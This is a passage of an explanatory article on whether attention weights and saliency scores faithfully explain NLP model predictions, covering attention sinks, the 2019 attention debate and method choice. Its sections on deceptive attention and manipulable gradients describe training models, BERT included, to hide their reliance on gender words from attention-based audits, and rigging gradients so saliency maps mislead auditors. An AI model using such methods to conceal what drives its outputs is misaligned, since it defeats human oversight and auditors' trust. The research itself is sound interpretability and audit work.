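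If the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, y falls by αᵢ(uᵢ − y)/(1 − αᵢ), which is the rate ∂y/∂sᵢ divided by the total attention on the other tokens before the removal. Removing a token this way therefore measures whether its effect, uᵢ, is above or below the weighted average, y.

Setting the token's embedding to zero gives yet another result, because it zeroes the token's key as well as its value. The token's attention score is then 0, but it still receives some attention because the exponential of 0 is 1. With the scores above, zeroing the embedding of "film" gives both words a weight of 0.5, and y rises to 1.0.

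| | "film" | "dull" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Effect | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Contribution | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Change in y per unit of attention score | −0.304 | 0.304 |
| Fall in y if the other weights stay the same | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Fall in y if the other weights are rescaled | −1.52 | 0.38 |
| Fall in y if the embedding becomes zero | −0.52 | 0.40 |

With rescaling, removing "film" changes the output four times as much as removing "dull", but in the opposite direction. The attention weights therefore identify the right word if only the size of the change matters, but the wrong one if the goal is to find the word that supports the label "negative".

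For long texts and this kind of model, Lopardo and colleagues show that a word's LIME score is about 1.5 times the difference between its contribution and that of the replacement token at the same position. A word that contributes about as much as the replacement token therefore gets a score near zero, even if both contribute a lot.

### The size of the value vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, studied how unequal the effects are in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. They write a head's output as a sum of αᵢf(xᵢ), where αᵢ is the attention weight and f(xᵢ) is the value vector after multiplication by the matrix that returns it to the size of the embedding. They measure ‖αᵢf(xᵢ)‖, the weight times the length of f(xᵢ), instead of αᵢ alone.

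Within a head, the length of f(xᵢ) typically varied by about 22% around its average. In the head with the widest relative spread, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. The distortion was worst for the separator token that BERT's input format places after each passage. Earlier studies had found that this token received very large weights, though changing them hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the token's vectors tended to be shorter where its weights were larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The short vectors largely cancelled the large weights, so the separator contributed little to the output of heads that put most of their weight on it. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

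Among ordinary words, rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 over all tokens), while the attention weights showed almost no such trend (0.06). BERT thus reduces the influence of words like "the" mainly by giving them short vectors, which a plot of attention weights doesn't show.

Including the lengths also helped when Kobayashi and colleagues used attention in a German-to-English translation model to guess which German word each English word corresponded to. In the best layer, the error rate fell from 29.8% with the weights alone to 25.0% with the lengths included. Because the test compares the scores with human word alignments, it shows that the scores became more plausible but is only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

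A vector's length alone doesn't determine its effect on the output. A long vector at right angles to w has no effect, and two long vectors pointing in opposite directions can cancel. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure accounts for the length of the vectors a head collects, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the model uses them.

### Several layers and many heads

In the one-layer model, the value vector at "film" contains information about "film" only. In a deeper model, it may already contain information about "dull". Suppose that in the first layer, the head at the position of "film" gives "dull" a weight of 0.7 and "film" 0.3, while the position of "dull" attends only to itself. In the second layer, the output gives the position of "film" a weight of 0.9 and the position of "dull" 0.1. If we multiply the weights along each route and add up the routes that lead back to "dull", it accounts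 for 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73 of the total, compared with 0.1 if we look only at the second layer's weights.

That calculation leaves out the residual connection, which adds each layer's result to the vector already at a position. If the old vector and the head's result count equally, "dull" makes up only 0.35 of the vector at the position of "film" after the first layer. The total for "dull" then falls to 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.415, and "film" leads again. The attention weights are the same in both calculations, but the leading word also depends on the relative sizes of the old vector and the head's result, which the weights don't measure.

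Brunner and colleagues measured the mixing in BERT by computing how sensitive the vector at each position was to every input token. The token originally at that position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total sensitivity after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, the original token was still the largest single influence at about 70% of positions, and a linear map could identify it from the final vector 93% of the time. It is therefore reasonable to label a position with its original word, such as "film", though the other tokens combined usually have more influence on the vector than that word does.

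Because the feedforward layers are nonlinear, they can amplify one part of a mixed vector, suppress another or respond only to a combination of the two, and the attention weights don't reflect any of this.

The ranking of tokens also depends on the rule for combining heads. Suppose one head gives three tokens the weights 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another gives them 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Averaging across heads ranks the middle token first, with 0.4 against 0.3 for the others, while taking the maximum ranks it last, with 0.4 against 0.6. Lopardo and colleagues note that researchers commonly use both rules. Neither rule accounts for how much each head affects the output, or for heads whose results cancel. Later methods combine or correct the weights using more of the model's computation.

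### Attention sinks

Large language models have a close counterpart to the word "film" in the toy example, which gets much attention but has little effect. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that these models direct a great deal of attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. They called these tokens attention sinks.

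"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" discovered the importance of sinks in an attempt to save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens available to the attention heads. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a perfect score is 1. On a long book, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a perplexity of 5,158 with the last 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 with the first four tokens plus the last 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so the position of these tokens matters far more than their content.

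Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to softmax. The first tokens make up a large part of its denominator, so removing them sharply increases the remaining weights, as deleting "film" did for "dull". Removing a sink therefore has a large effect, even though its content matters very little.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token exceeds 0.3. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% had one on random tokens. The first token's value vectors were also much shorter than average. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt to the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 goes to the token that marks the beginning of the text.

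Sinks occur partly because attention weights must sum to one even when no token has useful information for a head. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. At all other positions, it attends to the first token. That token has the shortest value vector, so the head adds almost nothing.

Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a simple task forces a one-layer softmax model to form an attention sink. The model must output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero at every other position. At those other positions, any token that gets substantial weight must have a value vector near zero. Ordinary tokens can't have such vectors, because the model needs their values for the average. Only the first token, which has no content in this task,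 can take the weight. If ReLU replaces softmax, the weights no longer have to sum to one, and the same task needs no sink. Gu and colleagues likewise saw no sinks in language models of up to a billion parameters that used sigmoid attention without normalisation.

Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks also help by limiting the mixing of information between positions. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change altered the other positions much more if they had removed the beginning-of-text token. This supports their account, but removing a token that was always present in training also disturbs the model in other ways.

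*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that in Llama 2 7B, the first token's vector becomes extremely long at the same layer where the sink appears, and suggests that the length triggers the sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain the link in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). An early feedforward layer gives a few entries of the vector enormous values, and normalisation then shrinks the other entries. This produces nearly the same vector for any first token, so its key is nearly constant and queries can reliably match it.

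Their training experiments show that sinks do not depend on the enormous values. An extra normalisation step reduced the largest value in a 7-billion-parameter model from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink hardly changed (46.0% to 44.7%). *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) also concludes that sinks have no universal mechanism, since other models form them without the components that produce them in GPT-2.

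Sun and colleagues nearly eliminated sinks, with little increase in perplexity, by adding gates that scale each head's output according to the current input. They conclude that sinks aren't necessary for good language modelling. This is compatible with Ran-Milo's proof that certain tasks require sinks under ordinary softmax attention, because a gate gives the model another way to switch a head off.

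Ignoring the first token and rescaling the rest can mislead anyone who reads attention weights as an explanation, because it can make a nearly inactive head look strongly focused on one word. If a head gives the first token 0.95 and two words 0.04 and 0.01, rescaling turns the last two weights into 0.8 and 0.2. Ignoring only the first token can also leave other sinks in place. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025), which covers 11 model families, reports weaker sinks on other tokens, mostly starting in the middle layers and lasting for a varying number of layers.

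## What did the first experiments comparing attention with saliency show?

In 2019, two groups tested whether attention weights identify the inputs that matter to a text classifier, and both found the weights unreliable. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with saliency scores, then changed the weights to see whether the predictions changed. Serrano and Smith removed the parts of each text with the highest attention weights and counted how many they had to remove before the classifier's decision changed. Other researchers disputed what these results meant, trained models to produce misleading weights, and extended the tests to translation. Most of the classifiers had a recurrent encoder and one attention layer, like those described earlier.

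### Correlation with saliency scores

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should rank tokens in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. They trained classifiers on seven datasets, including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. They also trained models for question answering and natural language inference, in which a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

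To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of tokens and checks whether both rankings put the same token first:

τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.4 means the two rankings put 70% of pairs in the same order.

Jain and Wallace compared attention with leave-one-out scores and with what they call a gradient measure. They differentiated the output with respect to the 1 in the one-hot vector that identifies the token at a position. By the chain rule, this derivative equals the dot product of the token's embedding and the output's gradient with respect to that embedding, so their measure is the absolute value of gradient×input.

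| Dataset | Recurrent encoder, gradient | Recurrent encoder, leave-one-out | Averaging encoder, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.31 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Diabetes (discharge summaries) | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.38 to 0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN (question answering) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI task 2 (question answering) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
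| SNLI (inference) | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.43 to 0.44 | 0.53 to 0.59 |

The table gives the average τ between attention and each measure, or a range where the average differed between classes. Across the datasets, the average τ with the gradient measure ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for recurrent encoders and from 0.48 to 0.84 for an "averaging" encoder, which transforms each token's embedding separately, so that only the attention layer combines information from different tokens.

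Jain and Wallace computed the gradients with the attention weights held fixed, to measure how much the output changes when a word changes slightly but keeps the attention shown in the heatmap. These gradients leave out any influence a token has through its attention score. In the averaging model, the remaining score is close to the size of the token's contribution, |αᵢuᵢ|, which contains the attention weight as a factor, so some agreement is guaranteed. A recurrent encoder removes this guarantee, because each token can affect every hidden state and so influence the output through all the attention weights. Jain and Wallace suspected this, and argued that the mismatch comes from computing attention over hidden states that mix information from different words and then displaying it over the original words.

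Low values of τ could also come from noise. A long review contains many words that hardly matter, and their order is close to random in any ranking. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that the same noise should also reduce the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Those two measures agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, except on SNLI. Attention and saliency may still agree on the few most important tokens and differ only on the rest. Jain and Wallace also admit that any threshold for "enough" correlation is subjective.

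### Different weights, same prediction

In their second test, Jain and Wallace checked whether changing the attention weights changes the prediction. They kept each text's hidden states fixed, randomly shuffled its attention weights among the positions 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the output hardly changed, even when one token had originally received most of the attention. The main exception was discharge summaries that the model classified as showing diabetes. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are strong evidence of diabetes, so the prediction depends on attending to them.

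For each text, they then used an optimiser to search for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the output by at most 0.01 in classification or 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that don't overlap. The search often found weights with a divergence close to 0.69.

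In the "what a waste of time" review described earlier, the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and left the score at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of 0.006, and τ between attention and the gradient measure was 0.29. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one as the explanation is misleading.

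The experiment shows that the classifier's output doesn't depend on one particular set of attention weights, but it doesn't show which words the output depends on. In a recurrent network, the hidden state at "was" can contain information about "waste", so the prediction could depend on "waste" under both sets of weights. Saturation also makes the changes in the score look small, because the score is a probability close to 0. Raising its logit by 0.5 would move it only from 0.01 to 0.016.

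### Removing hidden states until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith tested attention weights on an easier task, identifying the important inputs to the attention layer. These inputs are hidden states, and the test ignored how they relate to the original words. Serrano and Smith set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and reran only the output layer.

Their models classified questions by topic or predicted a review's rating, with five or ten classes. Some models attended directly to words. Others were hierarchical, first combining words into sentence vectors and then attending to the sentences. Each design came in three versions, with a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder that mixes only nearby tokens, or no encoder. Across four datasets, this gave 16 models with encoders and eight without.

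Removing the most attended hidden state nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. But for the four hierarchical recurrent models, in 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the predicted class. Serrano and Smith therefore removed states in order of importance until the predicted class changed. If another ranking requires fewer removals than ranking by attention, the most attended states are not the smallest set that the decision depends on.

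They compared attention with a random ranking and two rankings based on gradients. One used the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight. The other multiplied this gradient by the weight. Both differ from Jain and Wallace's saliency scores, which used gradients with respect to tokens. In the one-layer model of the previous section, the gradient with respect to a weight is the effect uᵢ, and the product is the contribution αᵢuᵢ.

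The "Dull film" example shows how the rankings can differ. Suppose the classifier labels a review negative if y is above 0.3, and y starts at 0.48. Attention ranks "film" first, but removing it raises y to 2.0, so the label stays negative. The gradient and the product both rank "dull" first, and removing it lowers y to 0.1, which changes the label.

In ten of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking changed the decision with fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking took fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention often took slightly fewer removals still.

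The gradient was less successful at picking a single state. In 14 of the 24 models, removing its top choice changed the decision less often than removing attention's top choice. Removing the product's top choice changed the decision more often than removing attention's in all 24. This fits the one-layer formula, in which both the weight and the effect matter. None of the rankings is guaranteed to find the smallest possible set, but the comparison shows that attention often fails to find it.

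The results depended heavily on the encoder. Without one, ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by gradient, or better. With a recurrent encoder over words, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the hidden states to change the prediction, and for some models and rankings the median text kept its predicted class until almost none were left. Fewer removals were enough with convolutional encoders. Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few words over many hidden states. In that case, even a well-chosen short list of the most attended positions can't be a complete explanation.

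Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) later reported results more favourable to attention in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They used most of Jain and Wallace's datasets and, like Serrano and Smith, looked at hidden states. They grouped the most attended state from every text, then the second most attended, and so on, and estimated how much information each group carried about the model's output. With a recurrent encoder and the form of attention that Jain and Wallace mainly used, groups with higher attention ranks consistently carried more information. This relationship broke down when attention weights were nearly equal. Because each estimate pools a whole dataset, the results show that attention is informative on average, but it could still often be wrong on individual texts.

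### Do the alternative weights count as explanations?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their inference from alternative weights. Their first objection is that attention weights are not free parameters, because the model computes them with components trained together with the encoder and the output layer. Jain and Wallace bypassed those components and chose new weights separately for each text, so they never showed that any trained model would produce those weights.

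Their second objection is that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one. The classifier reduces an average IMDb review of 179 tokens to a single number, so it is not surprising that many sets of attention weights give the same result. The existence of another set doesn't make the original one false. A prediction can have several plausible explanations, but Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that it makes sense to require a unique one if attention is supposed to reveal how the model relates its inputs to its output.

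They proposed four tests. In the first, they trained the same recurrent classifiers with every attention weight fixed to the same value. If the classifiers perform as well this way, the task doesn't require attention, and experiments on it provide little evidence about whether attention can explain predictions. On AG News, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.960 with uniform weights and 0.964 with learned ones. They dropped both news datasets from the later tests.

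In their second test, they trained eight models from different random starting points to measure how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs. On SST, a set of short film-review excerpts, the weights were similar from run to run. On discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, they varied a lot even though nobody had tried to change them, which makes Jain and Wallace's very different weights on those texts less remarkable.

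In the third test, they took the attention weights from a trained recurrent model and used them in a simpler model that processes each word separately. The fourth test was to train an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. Its training objective was

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention,

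where a larger λ puts more emphasis on different attention. They also used the adversary's weights in the simpler model.

| Dataset | Recurrent model, learned weights | Recurrent model, uniform weights | Simple model, uniform weights | Simple model, weights from the recurrent model | Simple model, weights from the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
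| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On IMDb, the simple model reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the recurrent model's weights but only 0.700 with the adversary's. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that ordinary training gives attention weights some information about which words are useful, and that the adversary's weights lack it. Anaemia is the exception, which they attribute partly to its texts having few telltale words, making it hard for the adversary to move far from the original weights.

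This test shows that the weights are useful to another model, but not that they explain the first one. The adversary's weights did badly in the simple model, yet the adversary itself had an F1 score of 0.905 on IMDb. Its weights suited its own hidden states, which can contain information from other positions, but were a poor guide to the words at the positions they weighted.

The adversaries also partly support Jain and Wallace. With a smaller λ, one adversary matched the original model's IMDb performance (0.906), while its attention weights had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.405 from the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that a consistently trained model can have misleading weights, but that the search over individual texts made them seem much easier to get than they are. AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a plain-language account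 of their paper, therefore recommends testing attention for each task instead of judging it once for all models.

### Training attention to mislead

The study of deceptive attention mentioned earlier avoids the first objection, because its misleading weights come from the models themselves. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the training loss:

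penalty = −λ log(1 − A),

where A is the total attention on forbidden words. At A = 0.9 the penalty is 2.3λ, and at A = 0.1 it is about 0.1λ. The model can therefore lower its loss by moving attention off these words, but it is still free to use the information in them.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed most female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data so that gender would help predict the answer. A recurrent classifier reached 96.4% accuracy, compared with 93.3% when the biographies contained no gender words. After ordinary training, the classifier put 50.3% of its attention on those words. With the penalty, that share fell to 0.08%, but accuracy stayed at 96.4%, which the model could not have reached without the gender words.

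The method also worked on BERT. In a second task, the label depended entirely on gender pronouns, and BERT's accuracy was 72.8% without them. With the penalty, the classification token, whose final vector BERT uses for the prediction, gave the pronouns less than 0.001% of its attention on average, yet accuracy was 99.9%. The penalty worked less well on the two simpler models when the task was to judge a film review followed by an irrelevant sentence. Penalizing attention to the whole review reduced their accuracy as well as their attention to it, while BERT's accuracy stayed at about 91%.

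Pruthi and colleagues found two ways in which the simpler models got around the penalty. When the researchers set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero after training, the recurrent model still classified over 99% of texts correctly, because its encoder had already copied the information to neighbouring positions. The accuracy of a model with no encoder fell to about 50%. That model had been relying on its tiny attention weights on the pronouns, and it had learned much longer embeddings for them, so a small weight times a large vector still had a large effect.

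The researchers showed the highlighted biographies to three graduate students to test whether people would be misled. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and 0% with the penalised attention, although both models relied on gender. They rated the misleading highlights 2.67 out of 4 for how well they showed what drove the predictions, close to the 3.00 for ordinary attention. The sample was very small, but the students agreed almost perfectly.

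These results rule out attention weights as evidence in an audit if the developer has a reason to hide something. They don't show that ordinary training produces misleading weights. Gradients can be manipulated too. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) merged a trained model with a second network that dominated the gradients but didn't affect the predictions. Saliency maps then highlighted irrelevant words, such as "the" and "of", so an auditor who can't trust the developer can't rely on gradients alone either.

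### Tasks in which attention does more work

If some classifiers don't need attention, results from them may not apply to models that do. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) compared models that classify a single text with models that process two texts or translate. When they trained the models with uniform attention weights, average accuracy on single texts fell by only about 0.5 percentage points. On SNLI, a two-text task with three possible answers, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9%, close to chance. In English–German translation of image captions, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 31.3 to 20.9.

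Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention over a single text works only as a gate, which scales each hidden state according to that state's own content. In other tasks, such as translation and question answering, the weights also depend on the words translated so far or on the question. They conclude that attention reflects the model's reasoning in those tasks but not in single-text classification.

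The design of their inference model weakens this conclusion. The classifier receives only a weighted sum of the first sentence's hidden states, so in the basic version the second sentence can affect the prediction only by changing the weights. Making the weights uniform removes the second sentence's influence, so accuracy would collapse whether or not the most attended words were the important ones. The result shows that the model needs attention to carry information, but not that the weights rank words correctly. Jain and Wallace's correlations also weaken the conclusion, since with recurrent encoders they were no higher for question answering than for most single-text tasks.

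Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the most attention were relevant to the prediction. The annotators said yes for 84% of film reviews and 98.5% of bAbI questions, which are simple questions about a short story. When the researchers shuffled the attention weights, the model still got 84% of the reviews right, but only 24% of the questions. Annotators thus found the learned attention plausible in both tasks, even though the model could classify most reviews correctly without it.

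### Word alignment in translation

Translation allows a different check, because people can mark which source word corresponds to each translated word. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, used attention and saliency to predict these pairs. They first argue that attention can't distinguish between candidates for the next word, because the model computes the weights before it selects one. If two possible translations of a sentence continue with words that correspond to different source words, the same weights can't identify the right source word for both. Saliency can, because it is computed for a specific output word.

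Ding and colleagues tested convolutional, recurrent and transformer models. They made each model produce a human translation word by word and compared the predicted pairs with human annotations. The table gives alignment error rates (lower is better) for German to English.

| Method | Convolutional | Recurrent | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 38.5% | 42.8% | 53.4% |
| Average size of the gradient's entries | 39.0% | 41.0% | 51.1% |
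| The same, smoothed | 40.7% | 39.4% | 36.4% |
| Gradient×input | 33.1% | 47.5% | 77.7% |
| Gradient×input, smoothed | 27.3% | 31.4% | 36.4% |

Plain gradient×input did worse than attention in the recurrent model and far worse in the transformer. It beat attention in all three models only after smoothing, which averages the scores from 30 runs, each with random noise added to the embeddings. Ding and colleagues think smoothing helps because the transformer's output is so nonlinear that the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the surrounding region. Adding the same noise made attention slightly worse in all three models. In this experiment, the way the researchers computed saliency mattered as much as the choice between saliency and attention.

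The comparison also depends on which attention weights they used. For the transformer, they averaged the heads in the last layer. In Kobayashi and colleagues' later German–English experiment, attention weights from the best layer had an error rate of 29.8%, lower than any transformer result in the table. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but the choice of layer could account for much of attention's poor results here.

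Human alignments can also leave out words the model used, such as those that supply grammatical context. Ding and colleagues themselves advise against using word alignment as a benchmark for saliency methods, because alignments are often ambiguous. They suggest simpler tasks with a clear answer, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

### How far the results apply to transformers

Bastings and Filippova note that the debate mostly involved simple recurrent classifiers. Jain and Wallace limited their warning to such models, but their main explanation for the poor correlations also applies to transformers, since every transformer layer mixes information between positions. Pruthi and colleagues' result applies to transformers more directly because they obtained it on BERT.

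The correlation test works poorly on transformers. *Order in the Court* (2021) traces the practice of judging explanations by their agreement with one another to Jain and Wallace, and asks whether it still makes sense for a transformer. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) reports that saliency methods on a transformer hardly agree with one another. In two of its examples, the average τ across all methods was 0.01 and 0.05. A low correlation between attention and a saliency method therefore can't show that attention, rather than the saliency method, is at fault. Jain and Wallace's answer to the worry about noise also fails for transformers, because it relied on the saliency methods agreeing with each other.

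The finding that shuffling attention weights barely matters in recurrent classifiers also does not hold for transformers. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in BERT's layers, performance fell substantially even on single texts. In a recurrent classifier, shuffling changes only how the last step combines finished hidden states, while in a transformer it also changes the vectors that later layers receive. Transformers therefore depend on their attention weights, but the largest weights may not mark the words that matter. Lopardo and colleagues reviewed the debate in 2024 and concluded that it had not settled whether attention can serve as an explanation.

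## Why state the goal and the user before choosing a method?

The researchers who tested attention weights in 2019 seldom said who would use the explanations, or for what. Bastings and Filippova argued a year later that most of them nevertheless had the same goal and the same kind of user in mind, and that both point to saliency methods. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Most studies of attention as explanation aim to find the input tokens that matter most to a prediction, whether or not they say so.
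2. The user is usually a model developer, who wants to understand and improve the model. A developer needs faithfulness more than plausibility, because the model may not work the way people expect.
3. Saliency methods score each token's relevance to one particular prediction, and they typically take in the whole computation from the embeddings to the output.
4. An attention weight comes from one point in that computation, where the vectors may already mix information from several tokens.

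They conclude that for this goal and user, it is "impossible to make an argument in favor of using attention as explanation". They add that attention may still be useful to a different user with a different goal.

### Do the premises hold?

The description of the goal fits the best-known studies. Bastings and Filippova write that Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter all say they want to know whether attention weights faithfully show each token's responsibility for a prediction. The description fits Serrano and Smith least well, because they ranked hidden states rather than words. Bastings and Filippova suspect that the goal arose because attention gives each input one weight, which leads people to read the weights as describing the inputs.

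The goal is still too vague to pick a method, however. In the capped classifier described earlier, removing "film" changed nothing, yet "film" contributed a quarter of the score. Whether it mattered depends on whether the developer wants to know the effect of removing the word or its share of the score. Bastings and Filippova separate sensitivity from contribution but endorse no particular method, so their argument supports a whole family of methods that often give conflicting results.

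The claim about the user is harder to check, since papers rarely name one. Developers are not the only people who read explanations. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites a survey of clinicians who saw explainability as a way to justify their clinical decisions. A clinician needs to know whether the model is right about one patient, and even a perfectly faithful list of influential words doesn't show that. For developers, though, the preference for faithfulness seems right. A developer looking for shortcuts in the model needs to see implausible explanations, and a method that always highlights sensible words would hide them.

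Saliency methods take the whole computation into account, which is a good reason to try them first, but they can still score tokens badly. Gradient×input, for example, gives both tokens of min(1, a + b) a score of 0, and without smoothing it did far worse than attention on Ding and colleagues' transformer. A developer still has to test the chosen method on the kind of model in question.

The premise about attention holds for raw weights in deep models. It matters less in a classifier without an encoder, where each vector represents only its own word. In such classifiers, Serrano and Smith found that attention ranked inputs about as well as gradients did. Later methods combine attention weights with other parts of the computation, which makes the two families harder to separate. The premises support using saliency by default, but they don't justify the word "impossible".

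### Cost, and gradients as a yardstick

Saving computation is not a good reason to choose attention weights over gradient×input. The model computes attention weights anyway, but Bastings and Filippova argue that anyone who can read them already has access to the model's internals and can compute the gradient with one line of code. Integrated gradients takes many more passes through the model. That is manageable for a developer studying a few hundred predictions, but could be too much for a company that wants to score every output of a busy service. Even then, attention weights are only useful if they provide the information the user needs.

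Bastings and Filippova also point out that researchers in the debate often judged attention by its agreement with gradients. They ask why, if gradients are good enough to serve as the standard, researchers don't use them as the explanation.

Gradients aren't ground truth either. Chaszczewicz notes that judging one method by its agreement with another assumes that one of them is nearly ideal. A well-known 2018 test by Adebayo and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. It compared saliency maps for properly trained image classifiers with maps for classifiers that had random weights or were trained on random labels. Only two of the methods passed fully. Many of the others produced maps that looked much the same in every case, even though a network trained on random labels can't recognise the classes. Chaszczewicz also describes later work showing that the outcome depends on the combination of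 method and task, so a failure doesn't prove that a method ignores what the model has learned.

If gradients are unreliable, attention's low agreement with them is weak evidence against attention and no evidence for it. It is therefore still fair to question using attention by default, though this doesn't show that gradients are right.

Bastings and Filippova concede several weaknesses of saliency. Deleting a word can change the output just because the altered text is unlike the training data. Some methods give unintuitive results or violate basic axioms. More fundamentally, they accept that a list of token scores is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense", and that nobody can fully understand a deep model's prediction from the input tokens alone. Scores for pairs of tokens help a little, because they show which words depend on each other.

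As an alternative, they mention models that first select part of the text and then predict from that part alone. This guarantees that the rest of the text had no direct influence on the prediction, but the selection itself can encode information that the selected words don't express. If such a model learned to select a comma for every negative review and a full stop for every positive one, the part that makes the prediction could do so perfectly from punctuation.

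### Other goals, other answers

If a researcher wants to find out what attention heads do, the attention weights are part of what they are studying. For example, Barbero and colleagues used the weights of the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B to see when that head is idle. A saliency score would not have revealed this, because it combines the effects of all heads and layers into one number per token. The weights don't show whether the model needs the head, so researchers also switch heads off and measure what changes.

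Plausibility matters more when the goal is to show a reader good evidence for a label than when the user is a developer. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) compared two film-review classifiers that weight each sentence. One learned its weights as ordinary attention does. The other also learned from sentences that people had marked as supporting the label. Crowd workers saw two copies of a review, each with one model's three highest-weighted sentences highlighted, and chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label.

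The test used 166 reviews that both models had classified correctly. Workers preferred the highlights from the model trained on human markings for 43% of the reviews, preferred those from ordinary attention for 20%, and judged the rest equal. They also preferred ordinary attention's highlights to three random sentences, by 57% to 16%. Bastings and Filippova cite the study as evidence that supervised attention helps people finish a task faster, but Strout and colleagues didn't time the workers. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that highlight their evidence, describes the result more accurately as a preference.

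Even for readers like these, the best highlights depend on how they plan to use them. When both models misclassified a review, the one trained on human markings tended to highlight sentences supporting the wrong label, while the one with ordinary attention more often highlighted sentences supporting the right label. Strout and colleagues warn that they had too few such cases to draw a conclusion. If the pattern is real, the model that people preferred highlights better support for its answer, but ordinary attention may be more useful to someone checking for mistakes.

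Other users want to know what caused a prediction. Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, argue that attention is "by definition" not a causal explanation. They use the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which a researcher shows that one variable causes another by changing the first, holding other relevant variables fixed and watching the second. Attention weights depend on everything the earlier layers computed, so in their view nobody can change the weights while holding the other relevant variables fixed. They recommend that researchers look for non-causal explanations instead, such as the way a graph of the bridges of Königsberg explains why no walk can cross each bridge exactly once.

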